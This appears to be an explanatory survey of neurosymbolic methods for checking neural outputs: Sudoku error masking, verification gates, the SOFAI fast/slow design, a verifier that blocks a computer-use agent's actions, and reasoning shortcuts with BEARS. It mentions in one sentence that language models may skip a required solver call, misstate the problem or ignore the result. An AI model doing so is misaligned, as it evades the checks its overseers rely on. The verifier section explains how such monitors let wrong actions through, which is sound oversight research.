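2. A second network, the mask predictor, marks the cells that seem to break the rules, and the system blanks them.
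3. A symbolic solver fills the blanks with digits that satisfy the rules.

False alarms do less harm here than in relabelling. If the mask predictor blanks a correct 7, the other digits usually force a 7 back into the cell. Missed errors are more serious because the solver treats every remaining digit as given, and a single wrong one can leave the puzzle with no solution. The mask predictor should therefore blank digits it is unsure about. But if it blanks too many, the puzzle may have several valid solutions, only one of which is right.

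Training data for the mask predictor is easy to produce because a program can insert errors into correct grids and record their locations. Shakarian compares the trained network to a person's feeling that an answer is right, since both are black boxes that signal a problem without solving it. With the learned rules that flag a classifier's errors, by contrast, a user can see which condition triggered the flag.

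Cornelio and colleagues found that NASR generally beat two earlier neurosymbolic systems, NeurASP and SATNet, on Sudoku pictures. It was also more robust to noise than a pipeline that reads the digits and passes them straight to a solver. The gain was much smaller on photographs, where the task was to name the relation between two objects and the rules stated only which kinds of object each relation can link. A solver can correct little when the rules exclude few answers, and NASR improved on a purely neural baseline by only 1% to 2%, although this was most of the improvement those rules made possible.

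### Learning to mark errors from the rules

*Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents Abductive Reflection, a method that uses the same network to fill the grid and flag doubtful digits. The network's early layers turn the board into an internal numerical description. One output layer uses this description to choose the digits, and a "reflection layer" uses it to flag doubtful ones, so a single pass produces both. MiniSAT, a general-purpose logic solver, then refills the flagged cells.

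The reflection layer learns what to flag from the rules of Sudoku, without labelled errors. A grid earns one point for each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes that has no repeated digit, and ten more if it has no conflicts. The reward for a set of flags is the rise in this score when the system removes the flagged digits.

If a grid is correct except for one cell, which contains a 5 instead of a 3, the extra 5 creates a conflict in its row, column and box, so the grid scores 24. Removing it raises the score to 37, a reward of 13. Flagging the correct 5 in the same row instead usually clears only the row conflict, for a reward of 1. The layer can therefore learn which 5 to flag from the rules alone. Removing every digit would also clear every conflict, so training penalizes the layer for keeping less than 80% of the digits.

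Hu and colleagues compared methods of finding errors on a version of Sudoku in which each of the 81 cells is an image of a handwritten digit, with 0 for a blank. All the methods used the same neural network and solver.

| How the system found errors | Share of errors found | Time | Boards solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging the 20% of digits with the lowest confidence | 82.6% | 0.24 s | 64.3% |
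| NASR's mask predictor | 95.9% | 0.26 s | 82.7% |
| Abductive Reflection | 99.0% | 0.22 s | 93.5% |

An older form of abduction, which queries the solver about one set of cells at a time, did not finish within an hour. With 81 cells, there are 2⁸¹ possible sets.

Small differences in the share of errors found matter because one missed error can make the whole board wrong. For the same reason, accurate digit recognition is not enough by itself. A network that read 99.6% of single digits correctly solved only 67.8% of boards when it fed its readings directly to the solver. If its errors were independent, it would read all 81 images correctly on 0.996⁸¹, or 72%, of boards. Abductive Reflection also depends on good recognition, and its accuracy was only 77.8% when the digit reader had no pretraining.

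On typed puzzles, where there is nothing to misread, the MiniSAT solver does better alone. It solved all of them, while Abductive Reflection solved 97.4% and the network alone solved 55.6%. With MiniSAT, the flags reduced the time only from 0.227 to 0.217 seconds, which is within the margin of error. With a slower solver written in Prolog, the flags reduced the time from 105.8 to 31.9 seconds. Handing over part of a grid is therefore worthwhile when the solver is slow or the input is uncertain.

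Some systems use the rules without any marker. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), the solver can overrule any digit reading that conflicts with the rules. It corrected 20% of the grids in a harder set of visual puzzles, and the system solved 93.3% overall. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) instead adds a layer that goes through the network's outputs in a set order and gives each one the most probable value that earlier choices permit. The result always obeys the rules, but only 66% of the Sudoku boards were correct. The layer doesn't revise early mistakes, so later cells have to fit around them.

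### Checking every answer before accepting it

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, propose a verification gate for tasks where the rules are explicit, checking takes little computation and violations have serious consequences. A neural network proposes a complete solution and a symbolic program checks it. The system returns the solution if it passes and otherwise calls a sound solver, which never returns an answer that breaks the rules. The system's answers therefore always follow the rules, however unreliable the network is.

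They argue for the gate because neural solvers can do badly on unfamiliar puzzles. SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 clues, like those in its training data, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 clues. AKOrN, the best purely neural solver they discuss, still failed on 10.5% of the harder set. *Efficient Neuro-symbolic Learning* (2025) lists a similar drop for a diffusion model, which solved at least 99.2% of puzzles with about 34 clues but 0.2% of those with 17. But it also lists a network that solved 96.6% of 17-clue puzzles after training on 180,000 examples. The drops may therefore be due more to the mismatch between training and test puzzles than to an inability of networks to solve hard ones.

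With AKOrN as the network, 895 of 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles would pass the check and 105 would go to the solver. Every puzzle needs one run of the network, at cost N, and one check, at cost V. Only the rejected share also needs the solver, at cost S. If *a* is the share accepted:

average cost = N + V + (1 − *a*) × S

Kong and colleagues put the network's time per puzzle, N, at about 10 milliseconds and the checking time, V, at under 1 microsecond. The fast solver they cite, Tdoku, takes about 2.7 microseconds on a typical puzzle and 42 on the hardest. Even if each of the 105 rejected puzzles takes 42 microseconds, the batch of 1,000 needs 10 seconds of network time, at most 1 millisecond of checking and 4.4 milliseconds of solving, or about 10.005 milliseconds per puzzle.

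Sending all 1,000 puzzles straight to Tdoku would take at most 42 milliseconds, about 240 times less than using the gate. Kong and colleagues' formula for the computation required leaves out the network's running time, which makes the gate look faster than the solver. The gate saves time only when N + V is less than *a* × S. With these figures, the solver would have to take more than about 11 milliseconds per puzzle. The real threshold is probably higher, because AKOrN reached 89.5% by generating 4,096 candidate solutions per puzzle and voting among them.

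For typed Sudoku, the gate is therefore useful only as a demonstration. It makes more sense for problems that take a solver seconds or hours. The checker can also send the network details of the error, such as which two cells conflict, so that the network can try again before the system calls the solver. In a routing problem with delivery times, Kong and colleagues report that one neural method broke the constraints on 38.2% of routes, while another that refined its routes over ten steps did so on 0.03%. Each retry adds another N to the total, so retries are worthwhile only if they prevent enough solver calls.

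Kong and colleagues also want the check to be compulsory, so the gate doesn't let the model decide whether it happens. Many language models can already call a solver as a tool, but they may answer without calling it, misstate the problem or ignore the result.

### Valid answers to the wrong puzzle

The gate guarantees only that answers satisfy the checker's rules, so those rules need to be complete. If a Sudoku checker tested only rows, columns and boxes, a network could return the same valid grid for every puzzle and pass each time. The rules must also require the answer to keep the printed clues. Omissions are harder to notice in domains less well defined than Sudoku, as with the driving rule that did not mention fallen trees.

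The system also has to read the input correctly. If it misreads a 3 as an 8, both the checker and the solver work with the 8. The altered puzzle may have no solution, which reveals that something is wrong. If it has one, the system certifies a grid that does not solve the puzzle on the page.

Kong and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that NeurASP, which reads digits with a network and solves the puzzle with logic, satisfies every constraint "given perceived inputs". In the Sudoku experiment in *NeurASP* (2023), the share of boards solved equals the share of boards read correctly, because the solver makes no mistakes. NASR and Abductive Reflection can repair some misreadings because they let the solver replace clues as well as answers. But the rules can expose a misread clue only if it conflicts with the rest of the board.

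### A fast solver, a slow solver and a rule for switching

SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), a 2021 architecture, chooses a solver for a whole problem instead of for single cells. It is inspired by psychology's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A metacognitive module decides which solver to use based on the quality of the fast solver's answer, the available resources and each solver's past performance. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* that this worked better than any single solver, particularly when a language model was the fast planner and a classical symbolic program the slow one.

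*A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) extended the design so that the module can send a language model's answer back with feedback. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points have the same one. The module scores a colouring by the share of connections whose ends have different colours. If a graph has five connections and only one joins two points of the same colour, the score is 0.8. The module accepts only a score of 1, so it sends this colouring back for another attempt. After a set number of failures, it calls the slow solver.

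SOFAI-LM, the version that Khandelwal and colleagues tested, uses a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through problems at length) as the slow solver. The module calls the slow solver when the fast model runs out of attempts or stops improving, and can also give it the best failed attempt or the full history of attempts and feedback. For debugging code, the score is the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passes, and the module requires a perfect score.

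The main comparison used two small models, Granite 3.3 8B as the fast solver and DeepSeek R1 8B as the slow one. The problems were graphs with 5 to 25 points and faulty programs in Python and C++. Granite solved more problems when allowed more attempts, with most of the gain in the first five. With up to 15 attempts, it succeeded more often than DeepSeek on the largest graphs and on the programs, without handing any problems over to the slow solver.

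The improvement in success is clearer than any saving in time. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts by the fast model solve many more problems in much less time than the reasoning model does. But they also describe the reasoning model as faster on average, and the 15-attempt version as needing more computing time.

SOFAI-LM gives a weaker guarantee than the verification gate because its slow solver is another neural network, whose answer the workflow accepts as final. Some of the test graphs had no valid colouring, and the score used to check colourings can confirm a valid one but cannot prove that none exists, as a sound symbolic solver could. The debugging results also rely on unusually good feedback. A programmer fixing a new bug rarely has a complete set of hidden tests, or a service that reveals the expected output of one that failed.

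### Stopping an action on a computer

Office software has no equivalent of the Sudoku rules, so no solver can determine the right action. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turns repeated tasks such as filing expense reports into programs. Code specifies the steps that stay the same, while neural models find buttons and check what is on the screen. A finished program costs 15 to 217 times less per run than an AI agent that plans every step. But if an unexpected dialog box appears, the program's next click may land in the wrong place.

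A verifier therefore checks each action that would change something, such as a click, a keystroke or a command. It is a model that can read both text and images, and it receives the task, the action, a comment explaining the action, the current screen and a list of earlier steps. Its answer is "yes" if the action should go ahead and "no" otherwise. Instead of using only this answer, the system looks at the 20 most likely first words and calculates:

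p(no) = probability of all forms of "no" ÷ probability of all forms of "yes" and "no"

If the forms of "no" have a total probability of 0.72 and the forms of "yes" 0.18, p(no) is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. The system blocks the action when p(no) reaches a threshold, which was 0.78 in the experiments. Depending on the setting, it can then hand the task to a general AI agent, have the program revised or ask a person.

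To set the threshold, Suh and colleagues run the verifier without letting it block anything and record p(no) for every action. They then choose the lowest threshold that would interrupt no more than a set share of successful runs. They call this calibration, but a p(no) of 0.78 doesn't necessarily mean a 78% chance that the action is wrong.

The researchers tested two verifiers from the Qwen family. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of runs of correct programs in any setting. But when they changed the computer's starting state, this verifier let through 17 of the 24 actions it should have blocked, or 70.8%. Qwen3.8-27B let through 6 of the 24, or 25%, but wrongly interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of runs of correct programs. Each check took about 1.5 seconds.

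The 25% figure comes from only 24 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. Both models used the same threshold, so part of the difference between them may come from how readily each assigns a high probability to "no". A separate threshold for each would make the comparison fairer. The experiment measured the verifier's decisions, not how often the agent or person who took over completed the task.

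Suh and colleagues designed their verifier to err toward letting wrong actions through rather than blocking correct ones, because people who automate a routine task do not want constant interruptions. They assume that separate safeguards cover irreversible actions such as payments. If the verifier neither passes nor blocks an action, the action goes ahead. By contrast, the Sudoku gate returns only outputs that have passed a symbolic check.

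### Can a neural model check its own work?

Kong and colleagues give a general reason for using symbolic checkers, which they take from Kambhampati and colleagues (2024). A neural model answers by applying patterns it has learned, and a misleading pattern may lead it to a wrong answer. When the same model checks that answer, it applies the same pattern, so the mistake looks correct. On this view, self-verification is circular, and only an external check can catch the mistake.

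They also cite a proof that any neural network used to approximate a computable function will be wrong on some inputs. This rules out a neural verifier that never errs, but one that catches most errors can still be useful. There is also reason to expect a model to check solutions better than it produces them, which is what makes the verification gate attractive. For example, a network might learn to spot a repeated digit long before it learns to complete a hard grid.

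Abductive Reflection is evidence against the broad form of the argument. Its reflection layer shares most of its network with the layer that fills the grid, yet it found more errors than NASR's separate mask predictor. Relying on the network's own confidence in its digits, which is closer to what Kambhampati and colleagues had in mind, worked much worse. A detector can therefore share a network with the layer it checks and still find errors, if it learns from something else, here the rules. But these results come from one kind of puzzle, and Hu and colleagues did not report how many correct digits each method flagged.

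Results for models without such training are mixed. AKOrN uses its own internal score to choose among its 4,096 candidates, and one in ten of its answers still breaks the rules. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, Phi-3 beat a simple vote on only one of the two sets of problems when it corrected its own answers. Kong and colleagues point out that GPT-5 solved only 33% of a set of difficult Sudoku variants, but that result measures an older model's ability to solve puzzles rather than to check solutions.

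SOFAI-LM shows that a language model can often repair its answer once an external check has found the fault. This fits the view that the model's main weakness is detecting faults, but Khandelwal and colleagues did not test that view by comparing the external check with the model's own judgment.

A failed check may also be the judge's mistake, as results from Suh and colleagues suggest. The judges they used to develop their programs were also neural models, mostly different from the ones that wrote the programs. These judges rejected 69% to 94% of the unreliable programs but accepted only 11% to 40% of the reliable ones, so using a different model did not make the verdicts dependable.

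The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the information it received. A person reviewed 16 failed runs to find where each had gone wrong. One judge received the program's code and descriptions of how the screen changed, but not the output of scripts. It identified the right step, or one close to it, in 9 of the 10 failures that became visible on screen and in none of the 6 that happened entirely inside a script.

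## Models that reach right answers from wrong concepts

Error flags, solvers and verification gates check for wrong answers or broken rules. A model with a reasoning shortcut produces neither on its training task, because the wrong meanings it gives its concepts still lead to the right answers. The fault usually appears only when someone changes the rules or reuses the concepts for another purpose.

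### How a harmless confusion becomes dangerous

Suppose a driving network's "red light" output also responds to pedestrians, while its "pedestrian" output never turns on. If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, the car still acts correctly every time, so training on its actions provides no signal to correct these outputs.

Suppose a developer reuses this network in an ambulance. In their 2025 introduction to reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues add an exception for this case that lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. The table shows what happens in an emergency with this network and with one that makes the opposite mistake.

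| On the road | Correct action | Network that reports both as "red light" | Network that reports both as "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Go | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | **Go** | Stop |
| Both | Stop | **Go** | Stop |

The first network drives the ambulance at pedestrians, while the second makes it wait at every red light, which is much less dangerous. Both networks were perfect at the original task, so no test of their answers on that task could have distinguished them.

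Shortcuts can also undermine formal verification. Some verification tools use a model's learned concepts to state the property being proved, such as that a car always stops for pedestrians. If the learned "pedestrian" concept responds to something else, the proof doesn't establish that the car stops for pedestrians. But Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does little harm if nobody reuses the concepts or relies on the explanations.

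### Shortcuts as remappings

The formal definition compares the concepts that are really present in an input, *g*, with the concepts the network reports, *c*. A remapping, α, states which *c* the network reports for each *g*. If the network has learned the intended meanings, α leaves every *g* unchanged. The inference layer, β, then turns concepts into an answer. A remapping is a reasoning shortcut if the network is able to learn it and both of these hold:

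α(*g*) ≠ *g* for at least one *g*

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data

The definition also allows α to spread probability over several values of *c*, but remappings that give one definite result are easier to count. With three yes-or-no concepts, the driving task has eight combinations, of which six require the car to stop and two allow it to go. The answers stay right as long as α sends each "stop" combination to some "stop" combination and each "go" combination to some "go" combination. There are 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 ways to do this, and only one is correct, which leaves 186,623 shortcuts even if the training data include every combination. This count includes every such shortcut consistent with the training data, but most are so odd that a network may never learn them.

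### Four causes

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti et al., 2024) lists four factors that determine whether shortcuts arise: the knowledge, the training data, the learning objective and the architecture of the concept extractor.

The knowledge causes shortcuts when it gives the same answer for different concepts, as the driving rule does for pedestrians and red lights. Training on a second task with different rules can help. For example, if the training data included emergencies, a network that confused pedestrians with red lights would sometimes choose the wrong action.

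Gaps in the training data have a similar effect. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from their sums alone, and 3 and 2 appear only in the example 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Adding the example 3 + 3 = 6 would rule this out.

The usual learning objective rewards only right answers. Developers can add a term that requires the network to reconstruct the input from its concepts, which is difficult if the network uses the same output for pedestrians and red lights.

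The effect of architecture is clearest in the XOR task, where the answer is 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that processes both digits together can output either of two pairs for each of the four possible inputs and still get the right answer. That gives 2⁴ = 16 remappings, 15 of them shortcuts. If the same network processes each digit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Replacing XOR with addition removes this one too, because it would turn 0 + 0 into 1 + 1, which has a different sum.

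These remedies reduce the number of shortcuts, but Marconato and colleagues say that only labelling the concepts can prevent them in every task.

### How BEARS makes a model doubt its concepts

BEARS, short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts", accepts that a model may have shortcuts and tries to make it unsure of the affected concepts. This property is called shortcut awareness. Marconato and colleagues set three requirements for it:

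- Calibration: the model should be accurate and confident about concepts that shortcuts do not affect, and have low confidence in those they do.
- Performance: its answers should remain accurate.
- Cost: the method should not need expensive concept labels.

BEARS replaces the single concept extractor with an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs the system averages. It trains the first network on the answers in the usual way. It then trains each further network to answer correctly while reporting different concepts from the networks before it. When network number *t* sees an input *x* with the right answer *y*, training tries to maximise:

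log *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) + γ₁ × KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *p̄*) + γ₂ × H(*p*ₜ)

The first term is the log of the probability that the new network, combined with the rules, assigns to the right answer. It penalises networks that disagree with the others only because they are wrong about what the car should do.

The second term rewards disagreement about concepts. Here *p*ₜ gives the new network's probabilities for the possible combinations of concepts, and *p̄* is the average over the ensemble so far, including the new network. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *p*ₜ differs from *p̄*. With two networks, the divergence is zero if they agree. If one is certain that an image shows only a red light and the other is certain that it shows only a pedestrian, the average gives each possibility 0.5, so the divergence is log(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.69, the highest value two networks can reach.

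The third term is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and it rewards the new network for spreading its probability over several combinations. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. The networks tend to settle on the same shortcut if these weights are too small, and may disagree but answer less accurately if they are too large.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the result with a mixture of two remappings. Network A labels both red lights and pedestrians as "red light", while network B labels both as "pedestrian".

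| Image | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Green 1.0 | Green 1.0 | Green 1.0 |
| Red light | Red 1.0 | Pedestrian 1.0 | Red 0.5, pedestrian 0.5 |
| Pedestrian | Red 1.0 | Pedestrian 1.0 | Red 0.5, pedestrian 0.5 |

Each network uses a shortcut and makes predictions with certainty, but the average of their predictions is uncertain only about the two concepts they confuse. The average still predicts with certainty that the car should stop, because both networks imply this. A single network that gives each concept an independent probability usually cannot express this either-or uncertainty, for reasons the next section explains.

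The ensemble would also be uncertain about what the ambulance should do. When a pedestrian is ahead in an emergency, network A implies "go" and network B implies "stop", so the ensemble gives each action a probability of 0.5. The ambulance could treat this uncertainty as a reason to brake.

The example assumes that both networks have learned what a green light is. But the simple driving rule does not involve green lights, so training on the car's actions would not determine that concept either. A third network could use its "green light" output for something else, and a fully aware ensemble would then be uncertain about all three concepts.

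In theory, a large enough ensemble can be as uncertain as possible about its concepts without giving wrong answers. The proof assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. The ensemble could need one network for every remapping of the concepts that preserves the answers, a number with hundreds of digits for the real driving data. Marconato and colleagues use 20 networks for that data and 5 elsewhere. They argue that a small ensemble is enough if its networks' predictions differ strongly on the ambiguous concepts.

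Standard methods for estimating uncertainty are less suited to this problem. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a trained network and compares the results, while the Laplace approximation considers small changes to the network's weights. Both stay close to a single solution, so the variants they compare are likely to have the same shortcut. A deep ensemble trains several networks, but the training doesn't specifically encourage them to learn different concepts.

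### Tests on digits and driving scenes

One test, MNIST-Half, asks a system to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 4. It trains on only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the same network reads each digit separately, three sets of readings give the right totals:

| | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 |

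Images of 0 and 1 have only one possible reading, but the second shortcut also reads a 3 as "1", so an output of "1" is not fully trustworthy. 0 is the only digit that is always read the same way and never confused with another digit. This probably explains why Marconato and colleagues call 0 the only unaffected digit in one place and list both 0 and 1 in another.

They tested BEARS with DeepProbLog, which feeds a network's probabilities into a logic program much as the driving calculation does. The table shows expected calibration error for the answers and the concepts; lower is better. "Unseen sums" are combinations such as 2 + 2 that never appeared in training.

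| System | Answers, familiar sums | Concepts, familiar sums | Answers, unseen sums | Concepts, unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| With Monte Carlo dropout | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| With Laplace approximation | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| With deep ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| With BEARS | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

DeepProbLog's confidence in its answers looked almost perfectly calibrated on familiar sums, but its confidence in the underlying concepts was badly calibrated. Someone who monitored only the answers would have missed the problem. BEARS roughly halved the error in concept confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar sums, but it made answer confidence slightly less well calibrated on familiar ones.

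The concept error fell by similar amounts with two other neurosymbolic methods, Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss. But the Semantic Loss's answers to unseen sums remained poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.75. That method uses the rules only in training, and a separate neural output gives the answer, so uncertainty about the concepts may not carry over to the answer.

The comparison between methods is probably more reliable than any single calibration error. DeepProbLog read 43% of the digits correctly on familiar sums, so if it were always fully confident, its calibration error would be 0.57, not 0.69. To reach 0.69, it would have to be underconfident in many of its correct readings. That seems unlikely, so the accuracy and calibration figures may not cover quite the same thing.

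The driving test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images with 21 concepts and four actions (forward, stop, left and right). DeepProbLog alone had an F1 score of 0.72 for actions but only 0.34 for concepts. BEARS lowered the average concept calibration error from 0.84 to 0.58 and raised the concept F1 to 0.42, but the action F1 fell to 0.70.

Marconato and colleagues also report much larger improvements for groups of concepts. The error fell from 0.75 to 0.14 for the group related to going forward or stopping, and from 0.59 to 0.02 for the group related to turning left. But the groups together contain all 21 concepts, whose average error was still 0.58. The group errors are probably lower because they pool the concepts, so overconfidence in one can cancel underconfidence in another. The 0.58 figure is more relevant to someone who needs to know whether to trust a particular concept,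 such as "pedestrian".

It is also unclear how much of the improvement on the driving data came from disagreement between the networks, because the entropy term had ten times the weight of the disagreement term. The entropy term makes each network less confident, which improves the calibration of an overconfident model even if it hasn't found the ambiguous concepts. Running BEARS without the disagreement term would help separate the two effects. The entropy weight was zero on the digits, so those results are better evidence for the idea behind the method.

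### Asking people about the doubtful concepts

If a model can identify which of its concepts are doubtful, people can label those first. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a version of Kandinsky patterns, a set of artificial images of coloured shapes. Each puzzle has three images of three objects each, and the system must decide whether the third image shares a pattern with the first two, such as "all the same colour". Many shortcuts are possible because the rules don't depend on any particular colour or shape. For example, a network could classify every red object as a square and every blue one as a circle and still solve the puzzles.

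The researchers first gave the system labels for 10 red squares. In each round after that, it requested the shape and colour of the 10 objects it was least sure about. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Choosing objects by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random, and accuracy levelled off at around 75% with both approaches.

This is a good example of monitoring combined with control, although the control happens during training. The setting was easy in some respects, since the images were artificial and the researchers had already cut out each object. They did not repeat the experiment on the driving data, where an image has 21 concepts and labelling takes more work.

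### What BEARS leaves unsolved

Without new labels, BEARS left concept accuracy for the digits in MNIST-Half at 43%, and the system still got only 6% of the unseen sums right. Assuming it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence in those answers fell from about 98% to about 45%. That is a large improvement, but the confidence is still far too high for 6% accuracy.

BEARS also provides only monitoring, so developers still have to decide how the system should respond to low confidence. Low confidence in the "red light" concept shows that it may be unreliable but doesn't identify what the output responds to.

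An ensemble needs considerably more computation than a single network. Training time grows with the number of networks, and each new network must be compared with the others. On MNIST-Half, a training step for the fifth network took nearly seven times as long as one for DeepProbLog alone. Every prediction also requires running the whole ensemble. Marconato and colleagues think the extra computation is worthwhile in high-stakes uses, and it may well be cheaper than labelling 21 concepts in each of 16,000 training images.

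### Checking a task before training

Developers can also check a task for shortcuts before training. The basic method is to count the remappings that the network could learn while keeping every training answer right, then subtract one for the intended meanings. Marconato and colleagues explain in their introduction that if the count is zero, any model that fits the answers perfectly, given unlimited data, is guaranteed to have learned the right concepts.

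The guarantee requires each image to determine its concepts, which may not happen in fog, and the concepts to determine the answer. The inference layer's confidence must also fall when the network is uncertain between concepts that lead to different answers, as it does with the probability calculation in the driving example.

A quicker test works for tasks in which one network reads several items separately. The developer imagines every item showing the same concept and checks whether different concepts always give different answers. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 have different sums, but XOR fails because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 both equal 0. If a task passes, reducing errors in the answers also reduces errors in the concepts. This assumes the items vary independently. MNIST-Half uses addition but still has shortcuts because its training data contain only selected pairs of digits.

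Rsbench, a 2024 collection of test tasks, includes arithmetic, logic puzzles and driving scenes that are prone to shortcuts, along with a program for counting those shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) explains that the program lists every possible combination of true concepts and turns the count into a problem for a logic solver. This is feasible for MNIST-Half, which has 3,125 combinations, but not for Kandinsky patterns, which have about 387 million.

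Takemura and colleagues treat the meaning of each network output as an unknown. Their program writes the task's rules as constraints on these unknowns and confirms that the intended meanings satisfy them. It then excludes those meanings and uses a solver to search for any other solution. If there is none, the constraints permit no shortcut.

In a small example, four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The only constraints are that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two add up to 3. Even if no two outputs can share a meaning, eight solutions satisfy these constraints, and seven of them are shortcuts. Fixing the second output as 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two solutions. Fixing the first as 0 then leaves only the intended one.

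Takemura and colleagues prove that, when meanings are one-to-one, rules that exclude all wrong meanings must not allow any two concepts to swap places. They also show that checking for such swaps is not enough. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each is one more than the one before, counting 0 as the number after 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks the rules, but the outputs could still mean 1, 2 and 0, or 2, 0 and 1.

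They applied the method to eight rsbench tasks and stopped counting at 10,000. They also tested a simple repair program that finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one output to exclude it, and repeats.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if outputs may share a meaning | Shortcuts if they may not | Outputs fixed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
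| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Repair failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Repair failed |

The training sums in MNIST-EvenOdd pair even digits with even digits and odd digits with odd digits. Under the task's one-to-one shortcut, a model misreads every digit. For example, it reads 0 as 5 and 6 as 1, so its total for 0 + 6 is still correct. Something like this happened in the BEARS experiments, where the Semantic Loss system got 97% of familiar sums right on this task but only 1% of the digits. Solving the sums by hand gives six possible readings for the even digits and six for the odd digits, which makes 36 combinations, or 35 without the intended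 one. This agrees with Takemura and colleagues, but the BEARS paper reports 49 shortcuts.

A zero in the table does not guarantee that a trained network will learn the right concepts. Takemura and colleagues consider only one-to-one meanings and argue that this loses nothing when checking whether a task is free of shortcuts. MNIST-Half is a counterexample, because it has no one-to-one shortcut, yet networks trained on it misread most of the digits. The confusion of pedestrians with red lights is not one-to-one either, since both share an output. A developer should rely on the count of one-to-one shortcuts only if training prevents outputs from sharing a meaning.

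The driving results are hard to interpret for a different reason. For the four tasks that do not use handwritten digits, the researchers wrote two to eight artificial examples instead of using the full training data. More examples can only rule out shortcuts, so a count of zero would have been conclusive. A count above 10,000 shows only that many shortcuts remain with so few examples, and thousands of real images might leave fewer.

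In practice, repairing shortcuts looks harder than checking for them. Every analysis took less than a second with the limit of 10,000, although Takemura and colleagues prove that checking for shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every task. On BDD-OIA and the reduced Kandinsky task, the program had to fix every output, so the analysis saved no work. Even after fixing a concept's meaning, someone has to label examples of the concept and train the network on them before it can learn that meaning.

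The analysis can, however, help decide which labels to collect first. One strategy is to ask about the output on which the remaining solutions disagree most. In the example with four outputs, this finds the intended meanings in two questions, the fewest possible. BEARS chooses questions in much the same way, but it estimates the disagreement from trained networks, so it can also work when there are too many solutions to list.

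## Why some models cannot express doubt about their concepts

BEARS lowers a system's confidence in its ambiguous concepts by averaging an ensemble of networks. A single network would need less computation, but in most neurosymbolic systems it cannot express this kind of uncertainty, however long developers train it. An assumption about how the probabilities of different concepts combine prevents it from doing so.

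### Two readings of the same answers

The smallest example is the XOR task, where the labels record only whether two binary digits differ. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with images of handwritten digits. The correct reading and one that swaps 0s and 1s fit the labels equally well, so a system given images of a 0 and a 1 should assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the pairs (0,1) and (1,0).

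Most neurosymbolic systems assume that concepts are independent given the input. The network outputs a separate probability for each concept, and the system multiplies them to find the probability of a combination:

p(c₁, c₂, …, cₖ | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(cₖ | x)

The driving calculation made this assumption when it multiplied the chance of no red light by the chance of no pedestrian. The assumption allows concepts to be related in general, as traffic lights and pedestrians are, but not once the system has seen the image.

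Designers assume independence mainly to save computation. For the 21 yes-or-no concepts in the BDD-OIA driving data, a network needs only 21 outputs, instead of one for each of about 2.1 million combinations. Independence also makes it easier to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to an answer, though this sum can still take a lot of computation. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a common method turns the rules into a circuit that is fast to evaluate but can grow exponentially. The assumption also looks harmless when the image determines every concept, because an independent model can exactly represent certainty about a single combination.

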